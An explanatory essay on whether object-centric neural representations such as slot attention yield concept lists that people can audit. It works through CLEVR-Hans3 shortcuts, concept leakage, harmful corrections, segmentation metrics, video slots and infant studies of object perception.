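# Do object-centric learned representations give people a list of concepts they can audit?

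## What it would mean to audit a model's list of concepts

In object-centric learning, researchers train neural networks to represent a scene as a set of separate units, one per object, usually without labels. The idea draws on psychology, which describes how people see cups on a table rather than a field of coloured points, and can think about the cups one at a time. The approach also appeals to people who want to oversee AI systems. If a model's internal units match the objects and categories that people use, a person could read the list of what the model has learned to represent, check each entry and correct the wrong ones. How close real models come to this depends partly on what counts as a check.

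### The grey cube

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduces CLEVR-Hans3, a set of pictures of coloured blocks that a network has to sort into three classes. It is named after CLEVR, an older collection of computer-drawn block scenes, and Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unwitting cues. The blocks come in three shapes, two sizes, eight colours and two materials. A picture belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. Colour is not part of the rule, but the large cube is grey in every training picture of that class, while its colour varies in the test pictures.

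An ordinary image classifier, a convolutional network (CNN), got 99.55% of new pictures right when the cube stayed grey, but 70.34% when the colours varied. It had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training for the wrong reason.

A person auditing this network before anyone has shown it a blue cube would usually use a heat map, which marks the pixels that mattered most to the decision. It helps little here because a cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a bright patch over the cube doesn't show which of the two the network relied on. Even when Stammer and colleagues trained the CNN to use the right parts of the image, given the true outlines of the relevant blocks, test accuracy rose only to 70.77%.

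### Numbers without labels

A network receives each of these pictures as an array of 460,800 numbers, with three colour values for each of 320 by 480 pixels. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes on a new list of numbers. The next layer does the same to that list, and so on until a final list gives a score for each class. The lists in between are the network's internal representation. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are correct, but nobody assigns a meaning to any number in those lists. The network usually represents grey as a pattern across many numbers rather than as a single number, and each of those numbers is also part of the patterns for other things.

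Giving each feature a single meaning would not be enough. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a hypothetical network with separate features for colour and shape. The features for red, green, apple and pear all respond to a red apple beside a green pear, and the same four respond to a green apple beside a red pear. This is called the superposition catastrophe. In the block world, a large grey cube next to a small blue sphere gives the same readings as a large blue sphere next to a small grey cube, so neither a person nor the network's later layers can tell which scene it was.

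Giving each object its own unit removes the ambiguity. A slot is one of a fixed number of vectors (lists of numbers), each with room to describe one object. In slot attention, the procedure behind most current models, the slots compete for parts of the image. Greff and colleagues ask that such units keep information about different objects separate and share a common format, so that "large" is encoded the same way in the cube's slot as in the sphere's. The common format matters a great deal to a human reader, because someone who has worked out how one slot encodes colour has worked it out for all of them.

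A slot is still a list of numbers, typically 128 of them in the model from *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026), and those numbers have to be translated into concepts such as "grey". The object-based model that Stammer and colleagues built learned this translation from labels. Its slot module was trained on annotated block pictures to output each block's properties, and a second network chose the class from those outputs. This model scored 81.71% on the test pictures, better than the CNN, but it also relied on the shortcut and scored only 52.98% on the class with the grey cube. However, people could now see the shortcut, because a method that estimates how much each property of each block contributed to a decision pointed to the colour of the cube. A person could then respond with a rule that the model must never use grey.

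Six years later, the gap has nearly closed. Tiwari and colleagues use a separate set of numbers for each property of each block, and a logic program makes the decision. Their system reached 97.0% on the test pictures with property labels on 5% of the training data, and 98.4% with labels on 15%. With labels on only 1%, it averaged 71.2%. Replacing the large pretrained image network at the front with a plain CNN lowered the 15% result to 72.5%. People also chose the properties (size, shape, colour and material) in advance. The result is good evidence that a readable list helps, but it provides little evidence about whether a network would produce one on its own.

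### Objects, properties, categories and inventories

An object is a particular thing, such as this cup. In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) base the definition on physical cohesion and repeat a test for it, "grab some and pull". If you pull the cup's handle, the whole cup comes and the table stays where it is. They contrast things with "stuff", the parts of a scene that people perceive as texture or material, such as gravel. However, Greff and colleagues point out that a tree, a hole and a river are all self-evident to people but hard to define formally.

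A property is something an object has and can share with others, such as red. A category is a group of objects that people treat as one kind, such as cups, including cups that nobody has made yet. A concept inventory is the full list of things and properties that a model's representation can both tell apart and use. If a network's numbers differ between rubber and metal blocks but no later step depends on the difference, material is not in its inventory.

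Success with one of these doesn't guarantee success with the others. A model can give each of two cups its own slot and still have no category of cups, if the numbers in the two slots are no more alike than those for a cup and a shoe. A classifier can detect that a picture contains a cup without picking out any particular cup. An auditor should hope for an inventory of properties because it can be much shorter than a list of whole objects. For the blocks, fifteen property values are enough to describe all 96 possible kinds.

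It also matters whether the list describes the whole image or each object in it. A concept bottleneck is a model that must decide from a layer of named or nameable concepts, and most such models compute one list for the whole image. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a version for photographs that crops out the objects, computes a list for each crop as well as for the whole image, and then combines the lists. One of its test classes is "Pair of Pets", which a single entry for "dog" can't identify because it doesn't record how many dogs there are. Placing the lists side by side preserves which object had which property, but the number of entries grows with the number of objects. Adding the lists together keeps the result short, but a reader can no longer tell which object had which property, as with the apple and the pear.

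### Five requirements

An audit is a person's check of what each entry in the inventory means, whether the model uses it that way, and whether anything is missing. As a working definition, it needs five things:

- a person can recognise each entry;
- the entry affects the output as its label implies;
- the list covers what the model uses;
- retraining gives much the same list;
- a person can correct an entry.

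These can fail one at a time.

Recognition fails if an entry responds to red blocks and also to some grey ones. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), a system that learns concepts without labels, produced an entry like this. Such an entry may have a regular effect on the output and may come back every time someone retrains the network, but no ordinary word fits it, and an auditor in a hurry will mislabel it "red".

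An entry can also be correctly named and still carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose a model reports "large" as a number between 0 and 1, and gives 0.9 for large grey blocks and 0.8 for large blue ones. Both values correctly indicate a large block, but the later layers can use the difference between them to recover the colour, an effect called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines one form of leakage as an entry carrying more information about the final answer than the true label does: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the model's entry, C is the true label, Y is the answer, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. High accuracy on the labels does not rule out leakage. A better test is to set entries to their true values by hand and see whether the model's answer changes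 as an expert's would, a property called intervenability.

Coverage is different from completeness. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a list complete when it describes the task fully, so that once the true entries are known, the image adds almost no information about the answer. An auditor cares about what the model uses, which can be more or less than the task needs. Suppose the list has size, shape and colour but no material. It is then incomplete for CLEVR-Hans3, whose second class requires a small metal cube. A model that receives only the list will do badly on that class, but the auditor can see everything it relies on. Adding a side channel that carries unlabelled information past the list restores accuracy, but the auditor then sees less of what the model relies on.

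Designers add such channels because concept lists are usually incomplete. Labelling is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign and worth having. This is reasonable if the goal is an accurate model that responds well to corrections, but it is less reassuring to an auditor, because the added accuracy comes from information missing from the list.

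A network's list of concepts can pass inspection by itself and still be unstable across training runs. If someone trains the block sorter twice from different random starting weights, the first network may have one entry for grey, while the second spreads grey over three entries or fuses it with metal. The labels and corrections that a person worked out for the first network then do not carry over to the second, so people must repeat the audit for every new version.

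A person can make two kinds of correction. The first changes how a model uses an entry in general, as the rule against grey did. That single rule raised accuracy on the grey-cube class from 52.98% to 83.50%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. The classes are equal in size, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Results varied a lot between runs. When Stammer and colleagues instead supplied the true rule for every class, overall accuracy reached 91.31%.

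A person can also correct a single entry, for example by changing a cube's colour to blue when the model has marked it as grey. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that this can make the model's answer worse. They measure the harm as the expected error after a person corrects some set of entries, minus the expected error before. This could happen with the blocks if a side channel records dim lighting and later layers have learned to treat "grey" in a dim scene as probably blue. If a person changes the entry to "blue" but leaves the side channel alone, the later layers receive a combination that did not occur in training.

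Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm from correcting entries can be arbitrarily large even when each concept's information stays entirely in its own entry and the side channel carries nearly everything about the answer that the list leaves out, however strictly "nearly" is defined. Both conditions had been proposed as safeguards. In their experiments, less complete lists went with more harm, so poor coverage tends to make correction less reliable as well. Training a model to do well after a person has corrected every entry does not reliably fix the problem, because a list may have hundreds of entries and a real overseer will check only a few. Adding a training penalty for corrections that raise the error helped substantially.

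### Scoring the boundaries

Two scores common in object-centric research measure only how well the model's masks match human-drawn ones. A human-drawn mask is the set of pixels belonging to one object, and a model's mask is the set assigned to one slot.

FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, ignores background pixels and measures how often the model and the human agree on whether two foreground pixels belong together. It is rescaled so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. mBO, mean best overlap, matches each human-drawn mask with the model's mask that fits it best. The fit is the number of pixels the two masks share, divided by the number in at least one of them, and the score is the average fit over objects.

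Consider a tiny picture of sixteen pixels: four for a cube, four for a sphere, eight for the background.

| The model's masks | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Each block has its own mask, but each mask also takes in four background pixels | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The masks are tight, but one pixel of the cube goes to the sphere's mask | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| A single mask covers the whole picture | 0.00 | 0.25 |

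The two scores rank the first two rows in opposite orders. FG-ARI does not measure the spill into the background, so *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) treats mBO as the better measure of how closely masks follow objects.

FG-ARI is also misleading when a picture has only one object. All the foreground pixels belong together, so a model that puts the entire image in one mask gets a perfect score. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated this failure and got an FG-ARI of 1.000 with an mBO of 0.147. The problem also distorts comparisons of real models. *SPOT* (2023) reports that on Pascal, a standard set of photographs, a single mask covering the whole image scores 49.9 out of 100 on FG-ARI, about twice the score of the best trained model. Since such a mask scores 100 on one-object pictures and 0 on the rest, about half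 of those photographs must have only one labelled object.

mBO has a gap of its own. Tran and colleagues also simulated a model that captures the foreground well and chops the background into many spurious pieces, and it still scored 0.770 on mBO and 0.958 on FG-ARI. An auditor of that model would be reading a list padded with bits of wall. Even perfect marks on both scores would leave the auditor with neatly cut blocks and no idea what the numbers in each slot mean.

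### Why infants are a useful comparison

Human-drawn masks may reflect the vocabulary of the adults who draw them. Someone who outlines a cup and its saucer separately may do so as much because they have different names as because they look like separate objects. Language has less influence on infants, who divide scenes into objects before they have words for most kinds of thing. Greff and colleagues describe infants developing an understanding of objects within the first months, using gestures that stand for things by about eighteen months, and learning more categories and relations after that. A network trained without labels is in a roughly similar position, since it has to find its units without being given names for them. If its boundaries fall where an infant's do, an auditor has some reason to expect recognisable objects in the slots. That match wouldn't show whether the slots also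 hold recognisable categories, which infants mostly learn later.

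## How slot attention divides an image

Most current object-centric models use slot attention to set the boundaries that divide an image. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced this rule in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). It is short enough to work through by hand, and very little of it refers to objects.

### From patches to slots

The image first passes through an ordinary network (a CNN in the original version), which turns it into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one patch of the image. Locatello and colleagues add a code for the patch's position to each vector, because the later steps treat the vectors as an unordered collection and would otherwise lack direct information about which patches were neighbours.

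The model starts each slot as a random vector, drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread it learns during training. It then applies the same calculations to every slot. No slot is reserved for cubes or for the left side of the picture, so a cube may end up in slot 2 on one run and slot 5 on the next. This gives the slots the common format that a human reader needs, but it also means that "slot 5" has no fixed meaning. The random start is necessary because two slots that began identical would get equal shares of every patch, move to the same average and stay identical.

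Each round begins by measuring how well every patch matches every slot. Call the patches xᵢ and the slots sⱼ. Learned linear maps k and q convert both to vectors of the same length D, and the match is their dot product (multiply the corresponding entries and add up the results), scaled down by √D:

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

A softmax then turns the matches into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

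The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares of any one patch add up to 1. The slots therefore compete for each patch, because one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Standard attention takes the softmax over the patches instead, which would let every slot attend to the same conspicuous object. When Locatello and colleagues tried that version, it did much worse on both of their tasks.

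Each slot then collects an average of the patches, weighted by its shares:

wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₗ aₗⱼ

uⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ)

Here v is a third learned map, and the sum in the first line runs over the patches. Dividing by that sum makes the result a mean rather than a total, which made training more stable and raised the scores. Tran and colleagues analyse a side effect of this division, which is that a slot with no object of its own gets a full-strength update from patches that belong to other objects. For example, suppose one slot has a 95% share of each of four patches and another slot has the remaining 5%. After the division, both slots give each patch a weight of 0.25.

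Finally, a small learned network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU) combines the old slot with the new average:

sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

For each number in the slot, the GRU sets how much of the old value to keep. An optional second network refines the result, and the next round begins. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. After the first round, a slot's shares still covered parts of several objects, but by the second they mostly covered one. Running extra rounds on a trained model improved the scores, especially in crowded scenes.

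### Three rounds by hand

This small example leaves out the learned maps and the GRU, so each slot becomes its weighted mean, and it replaces 1/√D with a fixed sharpness of 5. Each patch has two features, redness and blueness. Two patches are reddish, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and two are bluish, (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). The slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so the first leans slightly towards red.

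The dot product of the patch (1, 0) with the first slot is 0.6, and with the second it is 0.4. Multiplying by 5 gives 3 and 2. The exponentials of these are about 20.1 and 7.4, so the first slot's share is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. The same calculation gives it 0.69 of the other reddish patch, 0.31 of (0.1, 0.9) and 0.27 of (0, 1). These shares add up to 2, so the new redness of the first slot is

(0.73 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0) / 2 ≈ 0.69

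and its blueness is about 0.31. The second slot moves by the same amount in the other direction.

| Round | First slot at the start | Share of (1, 0) | Share of (0.9, 0.1) | Share of (0.1, 0.9) | Share of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | (0.69, 0.31) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 3 | (0.81, 0.19) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

After the third round, the first slot is at about (0.90, 0.10). A slight initial difference has grown into a nearly clean division of the patches, because each gain in share moves the slot closer to the patches it already matched best.

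This depends on the sharpness. With a sharpness of 1, the first slot would move from (0.6, 0.4) to about (0.54, 0.46), closer to the other slot, and further rounds would merge the two. In the full model, the learned maps can stretch or shrink the matches, so training can affect how finely the slots divide a picture.

A fifth patch on the far side of the image, also with features (1, 0), would have the same dot products as the first patch. It would therefore have the same shares in every round, and both patches would go to the first slot. Two identical red blocks at opposite ends of a table would end up in one slot for the same reason.

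With a position code, the slots can separate them. Each patch gets two more numbers, (1, 0) for the left of the picture and (0, 1) for the right. Suppose two slots have the same colour entries but position entries of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The colour terms cancel, and the rest of the arithmetic is the same as before. The first slot gets 0.73 of the left-hand patch and 0.27 of the right-hand one, and later rounds widen the gap.

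Locatello and colleagues found that removing the position codes made the model much worse at separating objects. But even with the codes, a slot can cover separate regions, since a strong match in appearance can outweigh a difference in position. In *Spotlight Attention*, Chakravarthy, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) say the bias towards continuous regions is weak, so one slot may take in patches scattered across the whole image. Adding an explicit preference for nearby patches improved their results on both synthetic and real pictures.

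### Rebuilding the picture

Nothing so far tells the model which features to group by. That comes from the decoder, the part that turns the slots back into an image. In the original version, the decoder works on one slot at a time. It copies the slot to every position of a grid, adds position codes, and outputs four numbers for each pixel: three for colour and one for how strongly the slot applies there. A softmax over the slots converts the fourth number into a mask mⱼ, and the final picture is the sum of the slots' separate pictures yⱼ, each weighted by its mask:

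y = Σⱼ mⱼ yⱼ

Training reduces the squared difference between y and the original image. The error signal passes back through the decoder and all the rounds of slot attention to the first layers of the CNN, adjusting every learned part.

Slots tend to capture whole objects because each slot is a short vector. A slot that covered half a cube and half a sphere would have to describe both, and the other slots would have to describe the remaining halves. Giving each block its own slot allows a shorter description, because the parts of a block share a colour and a material and occur together in picture after picture. For such a model, an object is whatever can be described compactly as a unit across the training set. Locatello and colleagues say that slot attention "does not know about objects per-se" and could equally well group by colour or by region if the training task favoured that.

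In the team's own tests on pictures of puzzle-shaped blocks, one of five training runs cut the image into stripes. The team left that run out of the published score, noting that its high reconstruction error made it easy to detect. The model also doesn't treat the background specially. In most runs it spread the background over all the slots, and when the team trained five copies with extra slots, only one gave the background its own slot.

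On simple block scenes, though, the method worked very well, scoring 98.8 out of 100 on FG-ARI for CLEVR pictures with up to six blocks. It scored 98.5 on greyscale versions, so it wasn't merely sorting by colour. Locatello and colleagues also suggest that a person can look at the masks to check whether the slots have specialised in unwanted ways, which matters to an auditor. They add that more work is needed to establish how well the shares explain a network's final predictions.

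### From pixels to features

Slot attention failed on photographs. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) compared it with a baseline that divides every image into the same regular blocks. On MOVi-C, a set of computer-made scenes with scanned household objects in front of photographic backgrounds, both scored 43.8 on FG-ARI, and the blocks scored slightly higher on mBO, with 27.5 against 26.2.

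Their explanation is that a model can reduce its pixel error quickly by getting the colours roughly right. That happens to pick out objects when each object has one distinct colour, but a real cup has highlights, shadows and a printed pattern. Their model, DINOSAUR, therefore rebuilds something else. It uses DINO, a large network that other researchers had trained on unlabelled photographs. DINO describes each patch of an image with a vector of several hundred numbers, and these vectors tend to be similar across the whole of an object even where its colours vary. If h is the grid of DINO vectors for an image and y is the decoder's attempt to rebuild it from the slots, training minimises

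‖y − h‖²

The grouping step is nearly the same as before. Slot attention usually takes the DINO vectors as input too, and Seitzer and colleagues add no position codes because the vectors already contain enough information about position. On MOVi-C, the larger version of DINOSAUR scored 68.6 on FG-ARI and 39.1 on mBO.

Two control experiments show that the improvement came from changing the target. When Seitzer and colleagues kept DINO as the input but went back to rebuilding pixels, the masks turned into stripes. When they trained a new input network from scratch and kept DINO's vectors as the target, the results were about as good as the full model's. Three other self-supervised networks also worked as targets, so the effect isn't specific to DINO.

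Slots now work on real photographs, which helps an auditor, but much of what counts as "the same thing" comes from a pretrained network whose numbers nobody has labelled. That network, DINO, also produces similar vectors for objects of the same kind, so one slot may cover several dogs. How often this happens depends partly on the decoder. A decoder that rebuilds each slot's contribution separately tends to keep individuals apart. A transformer decoder, which is more powerful and rebuilds the patches in sequence using those already done, makes tighter masks but merges related objects more often. On Pascal, the transformer raised mBO by 4.5 points when the human-drawn masks outlined individual objects, and by 10.3 points when they outlined whole classes. The choice of decoder, which has nothing to do with any theory of objects, thus affects whether two dogs get one entry or two. The number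 of slots, which people also choose in advance, has a similar effect.

Later work has improved the masks without removing the problem. *SPOT* (2023) trains a second copy of the model to reproduce the masks of the first and varies the order in which the decoder rebuilds the patches. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) runs slot attention separately on the last four layers of DINO, matches the slots whose masks overlap most, and fuses them. The table shows the mBO scores, out of 100, that Bock and colleagues report for individual objects. COCO is a set of everyday photographs that often contain many objects.

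| Method | Pascal | COCO | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention rebuilding pixels | 24.6 | 17.2 | 26.2 |
| DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 31.6 | 42.4 |
| SPOT | 48.1 | 34.7 | 47.0 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 51.3 | 34.8 | 49.2 |

Most of the progress came from the change of target in 2022. The latest addition raises the score on COCO by 0.1 points. A score of 34.8 means that, on average, the overlap between an object and its best-fitting mask is only about a third of the total area they cover. Bock and colleagues report that their model still tends to put several people in one slot, which they regard as a general problem of object-centric models.

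### How much of the grouping is learned

If the pretrained features already resemble each other within an object, the learned parts of slot attention may not have much left to do. Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, tested this by removing them. Their simplified slot attention has no linear maps, no GRU and no other trained component in the grouping step. Each slot just moves to the weighted mean of the patches:

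aᵢⱼ = exp(β sⱼ · xᵢ) / Σₗ exp(β sₗ · xᵢ)

sⱼ ← Σᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

Here β is the sharpness. This is the procedure in the worked example above.

It is also very close to a much older method. In k-means clustering, each data point goes to the nearest of several centres, each centre moves to the mean of its points, and the two steps repeat. Soft k-means divides each point among the centres instead, with shares proportional to exp(−β‖sⱼ − xᵢ‖²). The squared distance expands as

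‖s − x‖² = ‖s‖² − 2 s · x + ‖x‖²

The last term is the same for every slot, so it cancels when the shares are calculated. The two methods then differ only in the ‖s‖² term, which penalises long vectors in soft k-means. When all the slots have the same length, the shares are identical if the dot-product version has twice the sharpness of soft k-means. In the worked example the two slots always have equal lengths, so soft k-means with a sharpness of 2.5 would give the same table.

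Joy and colleagues compared six grouping methods on Pascal. All of them received the same frozen DINO vectors, 196 patches per photograph with 768 numbers each, and sorted them into six slots. A trained decoder then rebuilt the vectors from the slots, so the whole system still had learned parts. Only the grouping step changed. These are the averages over three runs, out of 100, for the masks that the grouping step produced:

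| Grouping step | mBO, individual objects | mBO, classes | FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 38.3 | 40.8 | 18.6 |
| Simplified, no learned parts | 37.4 | 40.9 | 15.5 |
| Soft k-means | 33.5 | 38.6 | 22.2 |
| k-means | 30.5 | 35.6 | 25.9 |
| Simplified, with a sum instead of a mean | 19.2 | 23.0 | 49.9 |
| Soft k-means on a sphere | 19.1 | 22.8 | 20.4 |

Removing everything learned from the grouping step lowered mBO by 0.9 points for individual objects but did not lower it for classes. The gap was wider on the decoder's masks, where full slot attention scored 35.3 and the simplified version scored 32.2. Full slot attention also rebuilt the DINO vectors slightly more accurately. Joy and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned parts improve what the slots contain, while the competition alone is enough to form the groups.

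The variant in the row with the highest FG-ARI failed. In that variant, each slot becomes the weighted sum of its patches rather than their mean, so a slot with more patches becomes a longer vector. A longer vector has larger dot products with most patches, so the slot gains still more of them while the other slots shrink towards zero. In one photograph of a cat, only two slots remained. Using the mean prevents this because the mean can't be longer than the longest patch vector.

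Joy and colleagues also derive a quantity, an energy, that the failed variant tends to reduce. At very high sharpness it is

E = −½ Σⱼ ‖sum of the patches in slot j‖²

Merging two groups lowers the energy E whenever the dot product of their sums is positive. In the worked example, the reddish patches add up to (1.9, 0.1) and the bluish ones to (0.1, 1.9). Their dot product is 0.38, so merging even these clearly different pairs would lower E.

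This collapse raises FG-ARI, because a model that barely divides a picture can still get a perfect score when the picture has only one labelled object. Of the six methods in the table, the two with the best mBO have the lowest FG-ARI, and the one with the highest FG-ARI had nearly stopped dividing pictures. At least on Pascal, FG-ARI isn't enough on its own.

The main result also calls for caution because it comes from one dataset, one frozen feature network and three runs of each method, and the training task, rebuilding DINO's vectors, is not very demanding. The energy describes the variant that sums, not the simplified version that works, and Joy and colleagues offer only untested suggestions about what each missing component does. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues tried a similar simplified version on CLEVR pictures with a CNN trained from scratch, and it scored 75.5 on FG-ARI against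 98.8 for the full method. The learned parts probably matter less when the features already separate objects well, as DINO's do, which would reconcile the two findings.

If that is right, the grouping step could be one of the easier parts of such a model to audit. A person can calculate exactly why a patch went to one slot rather than another, and a slot is an average of patch vectors. The 768 numbers in each vector are harder to audit.

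### Carrying slots through a video

Slot attention applied separately to each frame of a video doesn't reliably keep an object in the same slot, because the slots start at random every time. A cube in slot 2 may be in slot 5 a moment later. Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues measured this problem in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021), using videos of simple moving shapes and a form of FG-ARI that requires an object to keep the same slot throughout. Frame-by-frame slot attention scored 7.3, while their video version, SAVi, scored 92.8.

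SAVi starts each frame with the slots from the one before. If Sₜ is the set of slots at the start of frame t and xₜ is the frame's features, then

Ŝₜ = Correct(Sₜ, xₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = Predict(Ŝₜ)

The correction step is ordinary slot attention, often run for only one round because the slots already start near the right answer. The prediction step is a small transformer that exchanges information between the slots, so it can account for a collision when estimating what comes next.

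For more realistic scenes, Kipf and colleagues changed the target from colours to optical flow, which records how each pixel moves between frames. They also gave the model a hint about each object in the first frame, such as the position of its centre. With those centres it scored 78.3 on videos of scanned objects against photographic backgrounds, but the hints had already supplied the number of objects and their starting positions. *SAVi++* (2022) extended the approach to real footage by using sparse depth measurements as targets. When Seitzer and colleagues trained that model without hints, it scored only 30.0 on single frames of MOVi-C, even with optical flow as the target. They note, however, that its designers hadn't intended it for that setting.

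Newer systems mostly rebuild pretrained features, as DINOSAUR does, and need neither hints nor depth. Their remaining difficulty is that a slot must change with the object's appearance but still be recognisable as the same slot. Tran and colleagues split each slot into two vectors, one for the object's appearance in the current frame and one for its identity. They also weaken updates to slots with small shares by multiplying each weight by the square root of the share. In the earlier example, this would cut the weights of the slot with 5% of each patch from 0.25 to about 0.06, but leave the dominant slot's weights at about 0.24. *Occam's Razor* (2026) reserves some of each slot's numbers for what stays constant. In training, the model sometimes has to rebuild the previous frame by combining those numbers from the current slots with the changeable numbers from the earlier ones. This works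 only if the reserved numbers stay constant between frames.

Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result, using a simpler approach, in *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*. They point out that a decoder that works from the slots alone forces each slot to store its object's location. Their decoder also uses the features of the frame it is rebuilding, so the slots don't need to store location. They train only on still images. The system can then compute slots on the first frame of a video and reuse them unchanged for the rest, although refreshing them at each frame works better. On YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos, the version with refreshed slots scored 62.8 on mBO. Tran and colleagues had reported 45.8 two months earlier, and VideoSAUR, a system from 2023, scored 29.9 in their tests. Sabri and colleagues used a larger pretrained network than Tran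 and colleagues did, which may account for some of the difference.

A slot without a location is more like the description "brown dog" than a record of one particular dog. It can follow the dog across the frame because the description still fits, but it may fit a second brown dog just as well, as with the two identical patches in the worked example. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) also keeps the contents of its slots fixed and predicts only where their masks will go. It describes the slots as "object-centric components rather than guaranteed physical-instance segmentations". An auditor therefore can't assume that the number of occupied slots equals the number of objects in the scene.

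## What infants treat as one object

Slot attention tends to group the parts of a picture that look alike, whereas infants of three or four months group surfaces that are connected or that move together, and make almost no use of colour and shape. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues established much of this about infants from the 1980s onwards, and researchers now use the term "Spelke object" for a connected, bounded body whose parts move together.

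### Measuring what infants notice

Infants can't say how many things they see, so most of the evidence comes from how long they look. In a habituation study, researchers show an infant one display until the infant loses interest, then measure how long the infant looks at new ones. Infants usually look longest at the new display that seems most different from the old one, which gives researchers a clue to what the infants took the old one to be.

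In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983), each infant sat in front of a curtain that opened to show a display and closed once the infant had looked away for two seconds. The trials repeated until the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half that of the first three. The new displays then alternated. Two observers who could not see the display watched through holes in a board and timed the infant's looks.

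If the infants now look longer at a broken rod than at a whole one, the break may be new to them, or broken rods may just be more interesting. To help separate these explanations, a baseline group sees the same two test displays after habituating to something that shouldn't make either one seem more familiar. If the baseline group doesn't prefer the broken rod, the other group's preference must come from what that group saw earlier. The baseline group also helps control for a small rise in looking that would probably occur on the next trial whatever appeared, because habituation ends when an infant's looking happens to be low.

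In the related violation-of-expectation method, researchers compare how long infants look at possible and impossible events, and take longer looking as a sign of surprise. This requires a stronger assumption than a habituation experiment does, because an infant can be surprised by an impossible event only if it expected something else. In a habituation experiment, the infant only has to notice a difference between displays.

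### The rod behind the block

In Kellman and Spelke's first experiment, 16 infants of about four months watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a wooden block that hid all but its two ends. After habituation, the infants saw a whole rod and a broken one, with a 10-centimetre gap where the block had been. The broken rod should seem new to infants who had perceived a single rod behind the block, and the whole rod to those who had perceived two short pieces.

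The infants looked at the broken rod 32.2 seconds longer than they had on the last habituation trial, but at the whole rod only 0.6 seconds longer. They had apparently seen one rod, although for half of them there were two pieces behind the block. The 16 infants in the baseline group, who had watched the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still, looked about equally at the two test displays.

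Kellman and Spelke then varied what moved and what matched. The table shows the average increase in looking time, in seconds, for 16 infants per row.

| What the infants saw first | Connected test display | Test display with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rod, both ends moving together | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Rod, only the top moving (baseline) | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod and block, both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
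| Still rod, moving block | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Triangle and block, both still | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Black rod above, speckled red shape below, moving together | 5.4 | 19.6 |

In the last row, the visible parts differed in colour, texture and shape, and their edges did not line up, but the infants treated them as one object because they moved together. The still rod had matching colours and aligned edges, and the triangle had a simple, regular shape, but the infants showed no preference between the whole and broken versions of either.

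Infants of this age could tell the broken rod from the whole one. Those who habituated to a whole, still rod in front of the block looked 8.9 seconds longer at the broken rod but did not look longer at the whole one. Infants also attended to the partly hidden rod. When the gap in the test display was larger than the block, so that some of the visible rod had disappeared, looking rose by 6.7 seconds. Kellman and Spelke conclude that the infants saw the rod continue behind the block but had no definite impression of whether its ends met. A person drawing masks for FG-ARI or mBO has to decide whether the two ends belong together, but a four-month-old looking at a still scene may not see them as either joined or separate.

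These results contradicted the predictions of two older theories. Gestalt psychologists held that people naturally see the simplest and most regular arrangement, so infants should have completed the triangle. Empiricists held that infants at first see only the visible fragments, so a broken rod should have looked familiar.

The 32-second figure calls for some caution because infants showed a strong preference on the first pair of test trials and none on the second. The direction of the effect is better supported. Later experiments found it when the rod moved up and down or towards the infant, and *Infant Sensitivity to Shadow Motions* (Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke, 1998) cites similar findings with infants as young as two months.

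### Surfaces in a scene

Objects that touch pose a harder problem than a rod with a hidden middle, because there may be no gap to show where one ends. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, reports that three-month-olds took two touching, motionless objects as one unit even when the objects had different colours, textures and shapes and their edges did not line up. By this standard, a cup and the saucer it rests on would be one object. The infants took the objects as two if a visible gap separated them, including a gap in depth, or if one moved against the other, even while still touching it.

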